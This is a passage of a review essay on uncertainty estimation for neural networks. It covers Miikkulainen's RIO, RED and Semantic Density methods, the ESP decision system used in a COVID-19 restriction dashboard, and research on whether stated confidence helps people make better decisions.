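*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, AAAI 2022) adapts RIO to classification, in which a network chooses a category. A classifier gives each category a probability, and the highest one is a rough measure of confidence. The adapted method, RED, assigns each training case a target of 1 if the network classified it correctly and 0 if not. A Gaussian process then learns the difference between the target and the highest probability. If a network gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.9 but was often wrong on similar patients, the Gaussian process might estimate a difference of −0.3, which lowers the confidence score to 0.6. The diagnosis stays the same, but a hospital could send cases with low scores to a doctor.

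The tests compared RED with seven other methods on 125 datasets. The main measure was average precision, which is high when the misclassified cases have the lowest scores. RED's average rank was 1.39, and the next best method, using the network's own highest probability as the score, ranked 2.93. RED did significantly better than that baseline on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. It did better than Trust Score, which compares a classifier with a nearest-neighbor method, on 53 datasets and worse on 16. The gains on image networks were smaller. For one network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9%.

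This paper also came closer to testing against Monte Carlo dropout. When Qiu and Miikkulainen applied RED to classifiers that use dropout, it detected errors significantly better than the better of dropout's two confidence scores on 54 datasets, with no significant difference on the other 68. RED's variance also identified randomly generated inputs better than the highest class probability did on 101 of 125 datasets, which is some evidence that this kind of variance can flag unfamiliar cases. RED can't learn from a classifier that made no mistakes in training or validation, much as RIO can't learn from residuals that are all zero.

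Language models need a different technique, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, which they presented at NeurIPS, measure how closely an answer agrees in meaning with other answers that the model might have given. The method samples several reference answers to the same question. A second, smaller model then estimates the probability that each one contradicts the answer in question, $p_c$, or is merely unrelated to it, $p_n$. The agreement with that reference answer is

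$$K = 1 - p_c - \tfrac{1}{2}p_n$$

$K$ is 1 if two answers have the same meaning, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they contradict each other. Semantic density is the average of $K$ over the reference answers, weighted by the probability the language model assigns to each. If reference answers with 80% of the weight have the same meaning as the answer being scored and the rest contradict it, the score is 0.8.

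Qiu and Miikkulainen tested semantic density on seven open models from the Llama and Mistral families, using four sets of questions and ten reference answers per question. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic density was the best of seven methods in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, with values from 0.68 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. Four reference answers were usually enough. The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which some companies don't release. Most of the test answers were about a sentence long.

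AUROC measures only how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A semantic density of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer will also get a high score. The tested models are also several generations old.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to develop add-on methods, with good results. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) compares variance estimates added to a trained network with networks that learn to output a prediction and a variance together. The add-on estimates matched or beat the jointly trained networks on likelihood for every dataset except the song-year data. The paper also compares its method with conformal prediction, reporting both coverage and interval width, which the RIO tests do not report together.

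*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also gives some support for using Gaussian processes. Before any adjustment, nominal 95% intervals covered 86% to 90% of outcomes for a Gaussian process, 66% to 68% for a deep ensemble and about 50% for Monte Carlo dropout. However, the ensemble and the dropout network had no separate noise term, which was also a disadvantage for NNGP in the RIO tests. A simple rescaling raised the ensemble's coverage to about 95%.

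Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, name simple conformal prediction and Laplace's method as two popular ways to estimate uncertainty for a network that gives only point predictions. Laplace's method estimates how far the weights could move without fitting the training data much worse. Their own conformal method needs no set-aside cases, and its intervals are often narrower than those of simple conformal prediction.

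In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed functions that a trained network's units apply with Gaussian processes. Their method, GAPA, leaves every prediction unchanged. They count this as an advantage, whereas Miikkulainen and his colleagues present RIO's correction of predictions as a benefit. Which is preferable depends on the user. For example, a hospital that has validated a network's predictions may not want an add-on to change them. GAPA matched or beat strong rival add-on methods in their tests, but it needs access to the network's internals.

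Of these methods, IO-CUE is the most similar to RIO. Bramlage and Curio designed it for networks whose internals can't be accessed (*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, 2025). A small second network takes the first network's input and output and estimates the variance of its error. Unlike RIO, IO-CUE can learn that noise is higher for some cases than for others, but it doesn't correct the prediction. It had a better likelihood score than an ensemble of five networks on most of nine standard datasets, but it was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Bramlage and Curio flipped the images in a depth-estimation task, IO-CUE distinguished them from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble, although training on altered images narrowed the gap.

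Neither Bramlage and Curio nor Bergna and colleagues include RIO in their comparisons. The closest available comparison is with IO-CUE, which has been tested on some of the same datasets as RIO. RIO's NLPD was 3.24 on concrete and 2.83 on proteins, while IO-CUE's equivalent score was 2.85 and 2.68. The networks and data splits differed, so this is only weak evidence that IO-CUE, the newer method, is better.

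## Miikkulainen's case for stated confidence, and its use in COVID-19 decisions

Miikkulainen wants AI systems to estimate their uncertainty because people have to decide whether to act on the systems' advice. The fullest version of his argument is in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution*, which he coauthored. AI can search for a decision strategy, such as a policy for treating patients, but people are responsible for deploying it, so they need to be confident that it is good. The strategy must therefore be trustworthy, "i.e. express confidence". It must also make decisions that people can explain, and let them try alternatives until they feel sure it is robust.

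Miikkulainen makes the point more bluntly in his lecture slides, *Evolving Neural Networks for Decision AI* (2026). Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription (ESP), his team's method for finding decision strategies, predicts a decision's value, cost and side effects. He asks, "How can we trust it?" and answers that it "needs to estimate uncertainty of its predictions".

Neither text says that the estimates have to be calibrated, but the argument seems to need it, since a badly calibrated interval could mislead a decision maker more than a bare point prediction would. Miikkulainen comes closest to asking for calibration in his team's COVID-19 paper, *From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2020), which reports coverage and suggests a way to make the intervals "more reliable". *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues,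 2026), which Miikkulainen coauthored, mentions calibrating confidence as a practical goal for language models. However, it measures how well a model's answer to "do you know this?" separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which, like the AUROC scores for semantic density, isn't a measure of calibration. On the paper's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate ability, the training method raised five small models from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02.

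An official who sees an accurate interval should sometimes ignore the advice. Miikkulainen writes more about how decision makers come to accept a good strategy than about how they would spot a bad one. His employer, Cognizant, has a commercial interest in acceptance. It owns the RIO patent and a US patent on ESP that names him among the inventors, *Process and system including an optimization engine with evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescriptions* (Francon, Hodjat and colleagues, 2023). It also promotes semantic density as a way of "improving trust in high‑stakes AI decision‑making" in *Quantifying uncertainty in LLMs with Semantic Density* (Cognizant, 2025). This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but most of the evidence about these tools comes from the people who developed them.

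### How ESP works and why it needs RIO

ESP starts with records of past decisions. Each record has a context $C$, such as a patient's characteristics, the actions $A$ that someone took, and the outcomes $O$. A model called the Predictor learns from these records to predict what an action will lead to in a given context:

$$P_d(C, A) = O$$

The Prescriptor is a separate model that takes only the context and recommends actions, $P_s(C) = A$. Ordinary training doesn't work for it because the records show what people did, and nobody knows what the best action would have been. ESP instead evolves the Prescriptor from a population of random ones, often small neural networks. It uses the Predictor to estimate the outcomes of each one's recommendations, keeps the best Prescriptors, combines and randomly alters them to produce a new generation, and repeats. Users can then apply the best Prescriptor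 in the real world, add the results to the records and retrain the Predictor.

A hospital could test millions of treatment policies on the Predictor without harming anyone. But the Predictor's errors affect the advice, and the search favors strategies that the Predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 strategies would each lead to 100 cases of a disease, and the Predictor's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10. The Predictor will then predict about 68 cases for the strategy that looks best, so an official who adopts it will expect about 32 fewer cases than will occur.

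RIO can show the official that the 68 is uncertain. In this example, though, even an interval perfectly calibrated for a randomly chosen strategy would run from about 48 to 88 and miss the true number, 100. The effect would be smaller in practice, because similar strategies have similar errors. The search could avoid strategies with uncertain outcomes, but Miikkulainen and colleagues left that to future work. In their COVID-19 tool, users see RIO's uncertainty estimates, but the estimates don't affect which Prescriptors survive.

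Retraining the Predictor during the search offers some protection against its errors. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* describes a test in which the best strategy was a known sine wave. After 75 rounds the top Prescriptor had found it, even though the Predictor still rated an irregular curve higher. The surviving Prescriptors had been tested against many versions of the Predictor, each with different errors, so those versions worked somewhat like an ensemble. The 2020 COVID-19 experiments seem to have used a single trained Predictor, which would not give this protection.

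### The COVID-19 Predictor

In May 2020, Miikkulainen and his coauthors applied ESP to restrictions such as school closures and travel bans. Their Predictor is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its inputs are 21 days of case growth and the stringency of eight kinds of restrictions over the same days. It predicts a ratio, the seven-day average of new cases divided by the previous day's average, with an adjustment for the share of the population already infected:

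$$\hat{R} = (1 - g)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the growth estimated from recent cases, and $g$, between 0 and 1, is the reduction due to restrictions. The network's design ensures that stricter restrictions never lower $g$. If $h$ is 1.10 and $g$ is 0.15, the ratio is 0.935 and cases fall by 6.5% a day. To forecast further ahead, the Predictor uses its own prediction as the next day's input, for up to 180 days.

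Small errors compound in this process. If the true ratio were 0.965 every day instead of 0.935, cases would be 56% higher than predicted on day 14 and almost 300 times as high as predicted on day 180.

According to Miikkulainen's slides, the Predictor was off by 42% on average, compared with 64% to 247% for four alternatives. The team predicted the total number of new cases from May 7 to May 20, 2020, for each of the 20 countries with the most cases, and divided each error by the actual total.

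| Model | Average error in 14-day total | Average error in next day's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ESP's recurrent network | 42% | 0.510 |
| Linear regression | 64% | 0.902 |
| Support vector regression | 71% | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 95% | 0.512 |
| Standard neural network | 247% | 0.769 |

The recurrent network was hardly better than a random forest at predicting the next day, but much better over two weeks. The baseline models used default settings, and the paper doesn't compare the network with the epidemiological models that governments were using.

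The team then evolved 250 Prescriptors over 110 generations, which took about three days on one computer. The search minimized both the predicted cases and the total stringency of the restrictions, which stood in for economic cost. It produced a range of Prescriptors, from ones that recommend nearly every restriction to ones that lift them all. The official chooses among them, so "humans are still in charge", as Miikkulainen put it in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?*

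### From one-day intervals to 180-day bands

RIO turns the Predictor's next-day ratio into a normal distribution. Its input kernel compares days by the recurrent network's internal states, so this version of RIO needs access to those states. On test days, the 95% intervals contained 92.9% of outcomes, the 90% intervals 89.9%, and the 68% intervals 71.0%. RIO's correction reduced the average error only from 0.0338 to 0.0337.

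That coverage is good, but the test was easy. From the 30 most affected countries, the team kept the 17 where the Predictor was most accurate (20 according to the slides), removed days with a ratio above 2, and picked 14 random test days per country. Because the ratio comes from seven-day averages, a random test day shares most of its data with the training days on either side. The Predictor's average error in this test was about a fifteenth of its next-day error in the table above, although a few extreme days may account for much of the difference. The result shows that RIO's intervals were about right one day ahead, on ordinary days, in countries where the Predictor was most accurate.

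The public instead saw a band built from simulated forecasts. For longer forecasts, the tool draws a random ratio from RIO's distribution, feeds it back into the Predictor, and repeats this for each following day. After 100 such runs, it displays the band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Even a perfectly calibrated band of this kind contains only half of all outcomes, so anyone who took it for a 95% interval would be badly overconfident.

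The paper reports no coverage for the bands, and they may well have been too narrow. Each day's draw is new, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the ratio is near 1, independent daily errors with a standard deviation of 0.04 lead to a typical error of about 15% after two weeks, but if the Predictor is too low by 0.04 every day, cases end up 73% higher than predicted. Feeding the draws back in carries some of the error forward, but it can't represent a Predictor that is wrong about a country for weeks. Something like that happened when the team tested the tool on March 2020, and the Predictor forecast far fewer cases under Italy's lockdown than Italy had. For the UK, the team left out the bands because they were unreliable.

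The bands could still be useful. In forecasts for Italy from May 18, 2020, they were narrow under strict plans and much wider when a plan lifted most restrictions, partly because few countries had reached that stage. An official could see that the lenient plans were risky because their outcomes were uncertain, which a single predicted curve would not have shown. This is the best support in the COVID-19 work for Miikkulainen's argument for stating confidence.

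### The dashboard and the omicron surge

Cognizant's public dashboard ran from May 2020 to December 2022, with daily updates. Users chose a country, a date and a balance between cases and restrictions. They could then see the recommended restrictions and the predicted cases with uncertainty bands, and change the restrictions by hand to see how the predicted cases changed.

According to *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, the system's most notable success came in March 2021, when its models correctly predicted a huge surge in India while cases there were still low. The delta variant had already caused surges in other countries, so the training data contained the pattern. The chapter also says India could have avoided much of the surge by following the recommendations, but this claim is itself a model prediction. Iceland used the system to inform decisions about opening schools in fall 2021. The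 chapter calls the application "primarily a technology demo".

The system missed the omicron surge in December 2021. According to the chapter, this was because omicron spread everywhere at once, so the models could not learn from countries it reached first. People's behavior and the restrictions in use had also changed by 2022, which made the older data less relevant.

RIO probably couldn't have warned anyone about omicron. The Predictor's inputs were case growth and restrictions, and in a country about to face omicron these looked the same as in any quiet week. RIO would have found many similar days with small errors and reported a narrow interval. This is a worse problem than the cap on RIO's variance, which matters when a case looks unfamiliar. Once cases began to soar, the variance would have risen, but only up to the cap. Rudner and Toner warn that calibration can fail on new kinds of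 data, and here even the inputs showed no change. The news in late November 2021 gave officials a better reason to doubt the forecast than RIO's interval did, but the slides describe no way to enter such knowledge, because users could change only the restrictions.

### Whether stated confidence improves decisions

The COVID-19 work shows that developers can build RIO into a decision tool that covers many countries and changes daily. It doesn't show that the bands led officials to make better decisions, or to trust the tool more when that trust was warranted. Testing this would require giving some officials forecasts with bands and others forecasts without them, then comparing their choices, especially where the Predictor was wrong. Neither the paper nor the chapter reports such a test. Iceland's use of the system doesn't answer the question either, because officials there may not have used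 the bands.

Studies of stated confidence in other AI systems have had mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases. Having a doctor decide those cases instead helps a lot if the doctor is right in 80% of them, but not at all if the doctor is also right in 60%. Stated confidence is therefore most useful to people who know something that the AI doesn't.

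A stated number can also increase reliance when it shouldn't. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which showing people any accuracy figure made them rely more on the AI, even when the figure was 50% on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers who received earnings estimates, found that the way uncertainty was framed affected trust and reliance. This study is one of the few about predicted numbers, the kind of prediction RIO addresses.

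Other results are more favorable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which people made better decisions with intervals than with point estimates alone, and in which confidence scores improved medical diagnosis. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people make better decisions when the AI's confidence clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee that separation, since an AI that is right 70% of the time can be calibrated by stating 70% confidence for every answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when a calibrated model's stated probabilities were adjusted using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities.

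Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that users need to know both where an AI is uncertain and why it recommends something. The experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* gives this some support. Confidence alone weakly predicted whether people switched their decision, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

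*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested this more directly and found no benefit. About 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and their reported reliance on the AI didn't differ significantly either. They were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain, whichever explanation they got. Explaining the uncertainty may help in some settings, but it doesn't seem to help reliably.

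### The shift to readable rules

Miikkulainen's recent work on ESP relies more on explanation than on uncertainty estimates. In *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2025) evolve Prescriptors made of if-then rules. They say this achieves "trust by construction", and they don't mention RIO. The rules come from EVOTER, a method that Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) introduced as an alternative to explaining black-box models after training. One evolved rule raises an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, if a patient's average blood pressure was below 60 two time steps earlier and the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure is above 1.2. The rule missed 8.2% fewer cases than a clinically tuned baseline.

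Readable rules can expose problems that an interval would not. A set of diabetes treatment rules contained a condition based on race, which clinicians could find and remove. The loss in accuracy seems small, since rule sets scored within 0.1% of neural networks on heart failure and diabetes data. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rules that imitate an existing neural network, even without its training data. Some recent ESP work, such as *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), evolves neural networks as Prescriptors instead of rules.

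Rules explain the Prescriptor, but the Predictor remains opaque. Shahrzad and Miikkulainen report that their best diabetes policy achieved 99% on avoiding readmission, compared with 60% historically. No hospital had tried the policy on those patients, so the 99% is presumably the Predictor's estimate for the best of many candidates, and a search tends to inflate such estimates. A clinician can read every rule in the policy without learning how reliable the 99% is, and the paper gives no uncertainty interval for it.
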